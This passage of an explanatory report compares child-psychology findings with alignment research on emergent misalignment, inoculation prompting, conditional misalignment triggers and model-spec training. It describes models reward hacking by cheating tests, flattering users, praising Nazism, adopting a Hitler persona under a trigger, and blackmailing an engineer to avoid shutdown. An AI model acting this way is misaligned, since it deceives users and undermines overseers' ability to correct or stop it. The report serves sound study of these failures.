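Researchers then argued for decades about how far the finding extends. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled 96 experiments in 1994 and concluded that rewards do little harm to people's interest in a task, except when people expect a tangible reward merely for doing it. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan objected that this average included dull tasks, which people had little interest in to begin with. In their 1999 review of 128 experiments, people who expected a tangible reward for working on an interesting task later spent less free time on it, by 0.40 standard deviations, so the average rewarded person spent less time on it than about two-thirds of the unrewarded people. Praise increased free time on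 the task by 0.33 standard deviations, although the effect was smaller for children than for university students.

Cameron and Pierce answered with a larger review in 2001. They still held that the harm was limited, and found that rewards increased interest in dull tasks. Both sides accept the drawing experiment's result under similar conditions, and disagree mainly about how often schools create those conditions. On either view, a teacher who promises a sticker for every honest admission risks making pupils who would have owned up anyway less willing to do so without a reward.

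Teachers can also supply a reason directly, by telling children what sort of people they are. In *Attribution versus persuasion as a means for modifying behavior*, Miller, Brickman and Bolen (1975) repeatedly told one group of fifth graders that they were neat and tidy people, told another that they should be, and left a third alone. The first group improved considerably more. A Macmillan textbook chart shows a similar result for second graders who were told that they were good at maths, with follow-up tests several weeks after the first measurements.

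These results fit attribution theory, but "you are tidy" is also a compliment, and "you should be tidy" implies that the child isn't. In the maths study, a group that simply received rewards for solving problems also did well. So some of the benefit may have come from encouragement, whatever the children concluded about themselves.

### The same code for a different reason

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in February 2025, in which the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for ordinary help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers expected. It also started to give violent advice, praise Nazi ideology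 and assert that AIs should enslave humans when asked about things unrelated to code. On a set of eight questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour on many unrelated subjects.

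In one comparison condition, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the user's messages to request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on this version did not show similar misalignment, and neither did models trained on secure code. The researchers therefore suggest that the harm spreads because of the apparent intent behind the code, rather than the code alone.

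Like the drawing experiment, this design keeps the act the same and changes the reason for it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how much the reason could matter. Suppose a reader believes that 1% of assistants are malicious. A malicious assistant puts an unrequested flaw in its code half the time, and a good assistant does so by accident 1% of the time. After seeing one such flaw, the reader should think malice about 34% likely, and after two, about 96%. But if a teacher asks for the flaw, good and malicious assistants might both supply it 90% of the time. The reader's estimate should then stay at 1%, however many examples follow.

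The statistical account explains this result less easily. It predicts that training spreads to similar contexts, and a request for a Python function is not much like a question about ruling the world. A defender could reply that people who plant security holes also tend to write other malicious things, so pretraining links the two. That is plausible, but it is easier to say after seeing the result than before, and Betley and colleagues report that their findings surprised researchers in the field.

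Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Betley and colleagues cite work that found an internal feature connected with toxic characters. Training on insecure code strengthens this feature, which then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a model that had only been pretrained, so the later training that turns a model into an assistant cannot be the whole cause.

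### Asking for the behaviour you don't want

If a reason in the prompt can stop training on bad code from affecting the model's other behaviour, developers can add such reasons deliberately. Two groups had this idea independently and published papers in October 2025 under the same main title. In their method, inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction during training that asks for an unwanted behaviour, so that the model shows that behaviour less when the instruction is absent.

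Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the method in *Inoculation Prompting* with a harmless example. They rewrote the answers to a set of school maths questions in Spanish and in capital letters, then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on them. The model then used both Spanish and capitals in general conversation. They trained a fresh copy with the sentence "You always speak in Spanish" before every example, and removed the sentence for the test. This copy almost never answered in Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. A copy trained with a sentence about capitals did the reverse. In another version, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and the team added the sentence about Spanish only to the Spanish half. That model reliably answered in French.

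They then tried the method on insecure code. The instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, although the model still learned to write insecure code. A longer instruction that told the model its code often had a subtle error also worked, but a placebo with very similar wording but no mention of errors did not.

The other group worked on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task properly. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen 2 7B, on programming problems that each came with one visible test. Every solution in the training data cheated by returning the exact value the test checked for. Training on such solutions normally produces a model that cheats. When the researchers instructed the model during training to write code that worked only on the given test,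 it later cheated less and solved more problems. With two of their four instructions, it solved more than it had before training, even though it had trained on no honest solutions. The researchers think it still learned correct syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheating examples. Irrelevant instructions, such as one not to use C#, worked much less well.

The method is also sensitive to small changes in wording. To test sycophancy, Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which the user's answer to a maths problem was always right, which taught it to agree with users even when they were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this effect, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made the instruction far less effective. Models trained with instructions to praise the user praised less but agreed just as much. The effect of changing one verb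 is hard to explain with child psychology. The result for praise makes sense if the method only counteracts what the instruction asks for.

### Inferred character or reduced surprise

Tan and colleagues offer two ideas about why inoculation works. The first, which is close to attribution theory, is that training on harmful answers suggests malice and so pushes the model away from its usual helpful persona, but an instruction to be malicious "explains away" the evidence. The second is that an instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training has less to correct, whether or not the model makes any judgement about character.

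Suppose a model would answer an English question in Spanish with probability 0.05. If the training example is in Spanish, the penalty −log *p* is 3.0 nats (using natural logarithms). Putting "You always speak in Spanish" before the question might raise the probability to 0.8, which would lower the penalty to 0.22. In the simplest case, the pressure to make Spanish more likely is proportional to 1 − *p*, which the instruction cuts from 0.95 to 0.20. If the example is also in capital letters, the instruction leaves them as surprising as before, so training still pushes the model toward them at full strength.

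Kamin's blocking experiments had much the same structure. The instruction is like the signal the animal already knew, the rest of the conversation is like the signal the experimenter added later, and 1 − *p* is like the prediction error in Rescorla and Wagner's formula. So a theory from the behaviourist tradition also predicts that inoculation will work, without reference to what the learner thinks an act means.

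Tan and colleagues ran what amounts to a blocking experiment. They first trained a small model to write in capitals when its instructions began "You are Alice" and in Spanish when they began "You are Bob". They then trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of the two names in front. Bob's name protected the model from learning Spanish about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish did. Alice's name protected it from learning to write in capitals, but less strongly. These results favour the surprise explanation, because being called Bob is no motive for speaking Spanish.

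Wichers and colleagues provide more support for the surprise explanation. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it worked as an inoculation. The two measures were correlated in four of the five cases, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, yet some still worked. This result fits the explanation poorly but doesn't refute it. An instruction could raise the chance of cheating from one in a million to one in a thousand, which would halve the penalty from 13.8 to 6.9 nats, and a few hundred sample answers would probably contain no cheating either way.

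Surprise explains how much a model learns from an example better than it explains what the model learns. Tan and colleagues also trained models to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. These answers were harmless, but the models became somewhat misaligned, and the instruction about a malicious, evil assistant reduced the effect. A surprising answer about music could have taught the models only about music. For it to lead to harmful advice, the models must already have associated odd tastes with bad characters. Tan and colleagues suggest that the model "perceives" malign intent even here. That may be right, but then it is hard to predict which answers a model won't take as malicious.

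The two explanations also tend to make the same predictions. In the example with Bayes' rule, the reader would give the first unrequested flaw a probability of only 1.5%, and a requested one 90%. The flaw that reveals the most about character is also the most surprising. Separating the explanations would take an instruction that makes an act either innocent or likely, but not both. Being called Bob comes closest so far, because it makes Spanish likely without supplying a motive.

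### When a similar prompt returns

An inoculated model could have failed to learn the unwanted behaviour, or it could have learned to show it only in certain contexts. Wichers and colleagues give a rough formula that helps to separate the two:

change in the behaviour without the instruction = *k* × (*T*\* − *T*ₛ)

*T*\* is how common the behaviour is in the training examples, and *T*ₛ is how common it was in the untrained model's answers when the instruction was present. The difference between them is how much the model still has to learn, and *k* is the share of that learning that carries over once the instruction is removed.

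Suppose every training example shows cheating, the untrained model cheats only when asked, and *k* is 0.5 whenever a sentence from training is missing later.

| Sentence added during training | Cheating it causes before training | Cheating after training, without the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| An irrelevant sentence | 0% | 50% |
| A request to cheat | 80% | 10% |

The request reduces later cheating by 90 points, but an irrelevant sentence achieves 50 of those points just by changing the context. That change in context would also halve any useful skill the training was meant to add. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, Wichers and colleagues found *k* close to 1, which would make this problem minor, but other experiments suggest that it can be serious.

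In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested the classroom version of the insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on it gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers added a note to each question about preparing materials for a class, the rate rose to 7.1%, even though they also wrote that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, barely changed, at 0.3%. The innocent reason for the code had prevented most of the misalignment from spreading, but in GPT-4.1 it had also become a cue that triggered the misalignment that remained.

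Dubiński and colleagues trained models on about 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When a question used the same unusual format as the 90 examples, the models said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. The researchers then trained ten more models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as an inoculation. When tested without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1% of the time. With it, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than in models trained without the inoculation. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the name back at substantial rates. Results varied widely between copies, and with a differently worded inoculation the name returned only under very similar prompts.

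A pupil who understood the instruction as the reason for an odd act would not take the opposite instruction as a reason to repeat it. This result therefore counts against the character explanation and in favour of the statistical account, which only requires that the contexts be similar. Similarity here involves more than shared words. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the models' internal activity under different prompts. The prompts that most strongly brought back the suppressed behaviour put the model in a state close to the one the original instruction had produced. Similar wording only partly predicted which prompts would bring the behaviour back.

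Using an invented word does not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes an attempt to tie bad behaviour to an invented word for a quarantined environment. The researchers tried three new prompts without the word, and all three raised misalignment. Negating the original instruction often raised it too.

Stating the innocent reason for a wrong answer during training might help prevent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1, a Chinese open model, on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that presented the wrong answers as a game. When they later gave the model the same instruction with unrelated questions, 18.4% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% in another version, where the wrong answers came from a model that reasoned first and the training examples included its reasoning, for instance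 that the user wanted an incorrect answer. This result fits attribution theory, but the rate was already down to 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and kept only the answers and the empty markers around it. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on training the model on a stated reason.

A more promising remedy is to show the model where the behaviour does not belong. *Don't Inoculate Everything*, by Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, argues that when every example carries the same instruction, nothing in the training shows that good habits should continue without it or that bad ones should stop. The researchers gave some safe examples varied ordinary prompts, along with some prompts that negated the inoculation instruction. These examples made up only 5% of the original data, and were repeated until they filled a quarter of the training. Across five pairs of wanted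 and unwanted habits, the unwanted habit appeared under unrelated or merely similar prompts no more often than in models trained entirely on safe examples, though the original instruction still triggered it.

*Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) addresses that remaining trigger by training an inoculated model to give its normal answers even when the instruction reappears. Both remedies resemble the familiar classroom advice to teach a rule with examples of where it does not apply. They also follow directly from the statistical account, since they provide training data for contexts where the model would otherwise have to generalize from other contexts.

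### Inoculation or penalties

Penalising cheating, the more obvious response, favours cheating that goes undetected, much like the penalty for clumsy denials in the previous section. With inoculation, the developer doesn't need to detect the cheating. The cheating solutions keep their scores, but they now appear as answers to a request for cheating.

Inoculation has its own drawbacks. Wichers and colleagues note that developers must know which misbehaviour to expect before they can ask for it. In two of the six models they checked, inoculation made the model more willing to misbehave when a user asked it to. Longer training seemed to weaken the protection in some settings. However, adding the instruction to data that contained no cheating did not significantly harm performance on the task.

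*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compares these approaches directly on a small model, Qwen3-4B, in a coding task where the model could overwrite its tests and a medical conversation where flattery earned part of the reward. The researchers tried inoculation prompting and penalising detected cheating with negative rewards. The best interventions performed about as well as training in which cheating was impossible, without a significant increase in cheating, though imperfect monitoring and differences between training runs caused difficulties. The choice of approach probably depends mostly on how good the developer's monitor is.

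Anthropic has tested inoculation on a larger scale. According to Dubiński and colleagues, a team there led by Monte MacDiarmid found in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75% to 90%, and the company began using it to train Claude. The team also used RLHF on ordinary chat to try to repair models that had already learned to cheat. This removed the misalignment in chat, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents.

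Dubiński and colleagues suggest several reasons why Anthropic's result was better than most of theirs. The model trained on answers it had written itself under the same instruction, it reasoned before answering, and cheating on a test is less closely associated with evil than claiming to be Hitler. They tested the first reason separately, using GPT-4.1 and the wrong trivia answers. When they restored the instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Anthropic's main tests did not restore the training instruction, so they provide little evidence of what would happen if a user typed something similar.

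### What the comparison earns

The comparison with attribution theory counts as a tested prediction, but only for the narrow claim that a bad act spreads less to other situations when the learner has an innocent reason for it. The classroom version of the insecure-code experiment is a controlled test of that claim, and the plain statistical account did not obviously predict the result. The evidence from children is less direct, because it concerns drawing, tidiness and maths rather than wrongdoing. Inoculation prompting is better classed as a heuristic, since reduced surprise explains most of its success at least as well as attribution theory does.

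Labels probably don't affect children and models through the same mechanism. Miller, Brickman and Bolen told children that they were tidy, and the children became tidier. Tan and colleagues told a model that it was malicious and evil while training it on insecure code, and it turned out less malicious than a model trained without the label. The children remembered what their teachers had called them. A model doesn't remember its training prompts in this way. The developer removes the label before anyone uses the model, and only the changes to its weights remain.

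That is also why no sensible teacher would teach honesty by asking a child to cheat. The child would practise cheating and remember who had asked for it, and might reasonably conclude that the teacher did not care much about honesty. Teachers do ask for bad behaviour when everyone understands the purpose, as when a drama teacher casts a gentle boy as a villain. The teacher can usually rely on him to stop when the play ends, and not to start again because someone tells him never to act like a villain.

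## Explaining reasons compared with showing correct behaviour

Constructivism contains two separate claims. The first is that learners interpret an example through their existing beliefs, so those beliefs affect what they learn from it. The second is that understanding why something is right generalises better to new situations than only knowing what to do. The first could be true even if the second is false. A pupil's beliefs might affect how she interprets every example, even if explanations never helped her.

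Both claims have support from classic experiments unrelated to morality. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson read people a vague paragraph about sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once. People who were told beforehand that it was about washing clothes remembered about twice as much of it as people who weren't told the topic, and hearing the topic afterwards didn't help. In 1908 Charles Judd described boys throwing darts at a target under water, where refraction makes things look shallower than they are. Some of the boys had first learned about refraction, which made no difference when the target was twelve inches down, but when Judd raised it to four inches, those boys adapted much better. Judd published few figures, though other researchers found a similar advantage with air guns in 1941.

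Judd's result illustrates the second claim. Practice alone is enough for the familiar target, but the explanation helps when the target moves. For models, the claim would be that one that learned the reasons for refusing blackmail will behave better in unfamiliar scenarios than one that didn't, even if both refuse equally often in familiar ones.

### Reasons in moral education

The psychologist Martin Hoffman made explanation central to his theory of how children acquire morals. In 1967 he and Herbert Saltzstein distinguished three ways for a parent to respond when a child has, for example, pushed a playmate. Power assertion means shouting, spanking or otherwise using the parent's superior strength. Love withdrawal makes affection depend on good behaviour. Other-oriented induction explains the effect on someone else, such as that the playmate is crying because the push hurt him. Hoffman expected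 induction to work best because it connects the child's act with the harm, which can produce sympathy and guilt, and the child then adopts the parent's message as his own (Yavuz, Dys and Malti, 2022).

The evidence from families is consistent with this but weak. Yavuz and colleagues surveyed 301 parents of children aged four, six and eight by questionnaire, as described in the University of Toronto Mississauga's *UTM study reveals new insights on impact of disciplining children*. The parents reported both how they disciplined their child and how kindly the child behaved, so parents who see themselves as patient may also have rated their child generously. Causation could also run the other way, since considerate children are easier to reason with.

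Larger samples don't remove these problems. *Parenting and prosocial behaviors*, a meta-analysis of 124 studies, found a correlation of 0.174 between authoritative parenting and children's helpful behaviour, which accounts for about 3% of the differences between children. Authoritative parenting is also much broader than induction, because it combines explanation with warmth and firm limits. *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* argues that neither correlations nor "package deal" programmes can show which part of parenting matters. It pools nineteen studies that varied one thing at a time, but these cover praise, reprimands, time-outs and ignoring, and none isolates reasoning.

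A few older laboratory experiments tested whether giving children a reason changes what they do. In one that Ross Parke published in 1969, young schoolboys heard a loud buzzer when they reached for certain attractive toys. Some were also told that the toys might break and that the experimenter had no others like them. When left alone with the toys, the boys who had been given this reason touched them less. This is better evidence than questionnaires provide, although it covers only a few minutes in one room.

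In Lawrence Kohlberg's method, pupils do more of the reasoning themselves. The teacher presents a dilemma, such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug that his wife needs to survive but he can't afford. Pupils defend their reasons against classmates who reason differently, while the teacher asks questions without giving the answer. In 1985 André Schlaefli, James Rest and Stephen Thoma reviewed 55 studies of moral education and found that discussion programmes raised scores on a test of moral judgement by about 0.4 standard deviations. But people taking the test judge which considerations matter in a dilemma, and a pupil can get better at that without behaving any better. In 1980 Augusto Blasi reviewed studies of whether moral reasoning is linked to conduct, and about three-quarters of them found a link, though it was usually modest.

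The evidence from humans moderately supports giving reasons, but talking well about ethics is only loosely connected to acting well.

### Refusals with more or less reasoning

The warning applies to the blackmail experiment that opened this report. Training on plain refusals cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%, while training on refusals with ethical reasoning cut it to about 3%. Kutasov and colleagues produced the transcripts with ethical reasoning by giving the assistant an extra instruction. The most effective instruction described an assistant that admits uncertainty, strongly opposes deception, and argues openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. They deleted the instruction before training, so the model learned to write this way without being told to.

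Sample transcripts suggest that assistants in both sets gave reasons for their behaviour, but those in the second set spent more time on them. In one transcript from the first set, an assistant that assesses damaged boats refuses to sabotage a rival system, partly because doing so "would compromise my integrity". In one from the second, staff are comparing an assistant unfairly with other systems, and it could improve its position by altering the performance data. It notes that this would be falsification, goes through its obligations one by one, and decides to object through the proper channels.

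The 15% result is awkward for the constructivist claim. The test scenarios closely resembled the training scenarios, and boys who had only practised did well on Judd's familiar target. If practice failed even here, something other than a lack of understanding probably limited the model's improvement. A likely reason is that the model had little to learn from the first set. It already behaved well 78% of the time, and these transcripts were good answers of the kind it tended to write anyway. The experiments on inoculation prompting showed that training changes a model more when it would have been unlikely to write the text itself. Answers written under the temporary instruction were less typical of the model, so each one could change it more.

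Another finding by Kutasov and colleagues fits this explanation. During training, they placed an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved answers. Although following this instruction makes a model misbehave more often, training with it reduced later misconduct more than training without it. Good behaviour is more surprising after such an instruction, so the model learns more from it. This is inoculation in reverse, and explaining it requires no assumption about understanding.

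### Advice about other people's dilemmas

Kutasov and colleagues enlarged the set that included ethical reasoning from about 29 million to about 85 million tokens (fragments of text, usually a little shorter than a word), and misconduct fell to about 1%. They then got the same result with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The assistant in these conversations has no goal of its own to protect and takes no action.

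One randomly chosen example concerns a security architect for a power grid. Staff must approve any defensive measure that could affect more than 10% of the network, a rule adopted after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. Attacks now move faster than the approvals, and the architect asks how far to raise the limit. The assistant declines to name a figure. It asks why the earlier accident happened, suggests automating only minor, easily reversed measures, and points out that faster approval might solve the problem without giving automated systems more authority.

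Training on this advice changed how a model reasoned when it faced a dilemma itself. Without this training, a model that blackmailed Kyle often noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and then went ahead because its goal was important. So if writing about ethics does prevent blackmail, a sentence or two is not enough. After the training, a model considered five options, including exposing the affair to the company's leaders and trying to preserve itself by technical means. It concluded that the shutdown was a legitimate decision and complied.

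The advice also helped on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which resembled neither set and looked for a wider range of misbehaviour than the three honeypots. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of models trained on either the smaller or the larger set of honeypots. Anthropic's released models show a similar gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on synthetic honeypots and almost never blackmailed anyone in the blackmail test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on them.

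This resembles Judd's experiment with the moved target, in that scores were similar on the familiar test but differed on the unfamiliar one. But the 85 million tokens of honeypot transcripts also contained ethical reasoning. Because both training sets gave reasons, the audit cannot show what the reasons contributed. It is better evidence that near-copies of a test make poor training data.

Kutasov and colleagues also checked which steps in writing the advice mattered. Claude drafted each user's question, improved it, answered it under an instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, and then rewrote the answer with the relevant part of the constitution in view. Leaving the questions unimproved raised misconduct only to 2%, within the margin of error. Skipping the final rewrite raised it to 19%, close to the original 22%. Advice on dilemmas therefore did little without the final rewrite,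 even when Claude had been instructed to follow the constitution.

That revision also complicates the comparison of 3 million tokens with 85 million. The honeypot answers came from a temporary instruction, apparently without the same rewriting, so the advice may have needed fewer tokens partly because its answers were better, and not only because the format changed. The advice was also closer to the honeypots in subject than in form. A conversation about how much authority to give automated defences is fairly close to a scenario in which an AI resists a human decision. The advice's writers started from the problem that a model might take extreme action to advance its own interests, and derived principles from the constitution that addressed it.

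### The same cheeses, different values

The other constructivist claim, that learners interpret examples through their earlier beliefs, has a more direct test. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model, on different sets of synthetic documents. Both sets described an assistant that prefers cheeses such as cream cheese to cheeses such as Brie. One set attributed this preference to a belief that good things should be affordable, and the other to a fondness for America. The researchers then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed those preferences.

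The copies learned different values from the same conversations about cheese. The copy trained on documents about affordability favoured cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the one trained on documents about America took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed the same tendencies, but less strongly.

Bayes' rule explains why the order of training could have this effect. Suppose a reader is trying to work out whether an assistant favours affordable things, favours American things, or has no consistent taste, and starts with probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. Documents about affordability raise the probability that it favours affordable things from 5% to 20% and leave the probability that it favours American things at 5%. Documents about America do the opposite. The reader then sees the assistant choose cream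 cheese over Brie ten times in a row. An assistant with either preference would choose cream cheese 90% of the time, and one with no consistent taste would do so half the time.

| Documents read first | Affordability, before and after the ten choices | America, before and after the ten choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% → 49% | 5% → 49% |
| About affordability | 20% → 79% | 5% → 20% |
| About America | 5% → 20% | 20% → 79% |

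The choices nearly rule out the possibility that the assistant has no consistent taste. The other two possibilities predict cream cheese equally well, so the ratio between them stays at the four to one set by the documents.

Reading many documents about an assistant that likes America could make a model more pro-American with or without the cheese conversations, as the statistical account predicts. The constructivist claim is that the documents change what the model learns from those conversations, so the experiment has to show that the two together achieve more than the sum of their separate effects. In the table, the documents alone raise affordability by 15 points and the choices alone raise it by 44. Added to the baseline, these gains would give 64%. The actual figure is 79%, so the other 15 points come from the combination.

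In an independent reproduction, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) calculated this extra effect for both values in six small models. It was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginal in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. The largest was 20 points, for affordability in Mistral-Nemo, which showed no extra effect for America. Llama showed the reverse, with 16 points for America and none for affordability. In three of the six models, the documents about America produced stronger pro-American views without the cheese conversations than with them. Most of the documents' effect was direct. Baines and colleagues trained each version only once, whereas Li and colleagues averaged four runs, so some of the inconsistency may be noise.

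Baines and colleagues also built a cleaner version of the experiment, set in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They gave some models documents about clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others documents about clerks who choose the most profitable crew. They then trained both groups on 8,192 assignments in which the two policies led to the same crew. When the policies later led to different crews, the models given the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those given the profit documents chose profit 92% of the time.

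The effect was fragile. When the researchers changed 2% of the assignments to favour profit over the charter, the model that had read about the charter followed it only 13% of the time. Bayes' rule makes this less surprising, because a few decisive examples can settle which value an assistant holds, even among thousands that fit either value equally well. Suppose the reader in the cheese example once sees the assistant choose an expensive American cheese over a cheap foreign one. If that choice is nine times more likely from an assistant that favours America, the odds that the assistant values affordability go from four to one in favour to more than two to one against.

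The Bayesian picture doesn't explain why the model kept describing and endorsing the charter in conversation about as much as before. Its decisions no longer matched its stated principles, as sometimes happens with pupils who score well on Kohlberg's dilemmas. The first constructivist claim therefore holds for models at least some of the time, but the beliefs that shape how a model interprets one set of examples can stop influencing its decisions after training on a slightly different set.

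### Rules, reasons and more rules

Li and colleagues applied the same method to misconduct. They wrote a model spec about self-preservation that explains how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. The spec also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. They trained models first on documents about this spec and then on short conversations that applied it. They tested the models with email scenarios like the one about Kyle.

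| Training | Misconduct in Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with the assistant's reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then the same conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues tested Li and colleagues' released models and got similar results, with misconduct falling from 67% to 3% in the first model and from 51% to 11% in the second. They also repeated the test of a few contrary examples on the first model. When 2% of the conversations went against the spec, misconduct rose from 6% to 31% in models that had read the documents, compared with 65% in models that hadn't. Reading about the reasons protected the models at that level, but no longer did when 20% of the conversations were contrary.

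The documents helped most when conversations were scarce. When Qwen2.5 was trained on the documents first, it needed about one-fortieth as many conversations to bring misconduct down to the same level. Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000, and at the upper end Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, provided the conversations included reasoning. Both versions then showed close to zero misconduct, so a harder test might still reveal a difference between them.

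These results can't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of rules, since the documents contained both. Li and colleagues therefore wrote three versions of a spec around the same five rules. The first stated the rules and what they required. The second added the values behind each rule. The third instead added many detailed subrules, until it was as long as the second. The amount of training text was the same for all three.

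Adding reasons and adding more rules both reduced misconduct. Because the extra rules supplied no reasons, this result makes it harder to credit the improvement to understanding. Reasons had a clearer advantage in reducing policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify harm. For instance, it might cite a duty to protect the company as grounds for blackmailing the engineer.

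| Contents of the spec | Policy misuse in Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules and subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules and reasons | 2% | 0% |

This is the best evidence for the second constructivist claim. A subrule closes one loophole but leaves others that a model can exploit, whereas an explanation of the rule's purpose counts against all of them. The statistical account does not obviously predict that explanations would prevent this particular failure better than subrules of the same total length.

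But the finding did not hold up in another experiment. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, each on a different constitution with the same five rules. One constitution gave no reason for the rules, one stated that they were binding because the constitution assigned them, and one derived them from a value. The researchers then rewarded the models for answering harmful requests, which broke one of the rules. The three models became about equally harmful. They also argued about equally often that the rule against harm didn't apply, although reasons had prevented much the same failure in Li and colleagues' experiment.

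The two experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Rewards for breaking a rule are harder to resist than a tempting scenario. Khursheed and colleagues also trained only one model, and only once for each constitution. The reasons in the constitutions may matter more than these differences. The value in their third constitution was loyalty to America, and the reason it gave for not helping people do serious harm was that America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. Hoffman is unlikely to have expected that reason to work on a child. An inductive explanation would have described what happens to the person who gets hurt, and no version of the constitution was built around such an explanation. The experiment shows that an arbitrary reason adds little to a rule, but it does not show what a good reason would add.

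Another way to test for understanding is to see whether a model applies a rule it has read about but never practised. The charter in Baines and colleagues' trading world has seven clauses, but the assignments in this experiment demonstrated only five. Reading about the charter raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. They found much the same with an invented programming language, where practising some of its rules made models less likely to use the ones they had only read about. However, these clauses and coding rules are mostly arbitrary conventions that a pupil could not derive through insight, so the experiments are better evidence of the limits of description than of the limits of explanation.

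Developers are moving towards explaining reasons anyway. Li and colleagues present OpenAI's Model Spec as leaning towards explicit rules and Anthropic's constitution as leaning towards cultivated judgement, but that contrast has since weakened. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's guidance around five underlying values, so that models can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI added that its current models don't yet fully live up to the new version. It is exploring training methods to help them internalise the principles, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. Teaching models why the principles matter is therefore now a research aim at both companies, although the evidence for this approach is promising but mixed.

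### What besides understanding could explain the gains

Kutasov and colleagues showed that training text with more and better ethical reasoning reduced misconduct. They conclude that a model must learn why a behaviour makes sense, but their results don't establish this, because such text differs from plain refusals in several ways at once.

The answers that explain reasons are also better written, so the reasons may not account for all of the improvement. In the rewriting step that lowered misconduct from 19% to about 1%, Claude was asked to bring each answer into line with the constitution. This could have added reasons, but it could equally have removed bad advice, softened overconfident claims or made the assistant more cautious about taking action. The missing comparison is with answers that recommend the same actions with the same care and at the same length, but give no reasons.

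A stricter version would use empty reasons. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% of people agreed if they heard no reason, 94% if the person said he was in a rush, and 93% if he said only that he had to make copies, so an empty reason worked about as well as a real one. Researchers could train one model on good decisions with their real reasons, and another on the same decisions with reasons taken from unrelated dilemmas. If both models behaved equally well afterwards, the benefit would come from writing something thoughtful before acting, not from the logic of the reasons.

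Explaining reasons also adds text about the subject, and the extra text alone may help. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one copy of a model on stories and articles about AIs behaving well and another on stories and articles about AIs behaving badly. On most tests in chat, the two copies did about equally well, and neither did worse than a copy trained without the extra documents. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have worked by making the topic more prominent, whatever conduct they described. This objection applies less to Li and colleagues' three specs, because the amount of text was equal and all of it was about the same rules.

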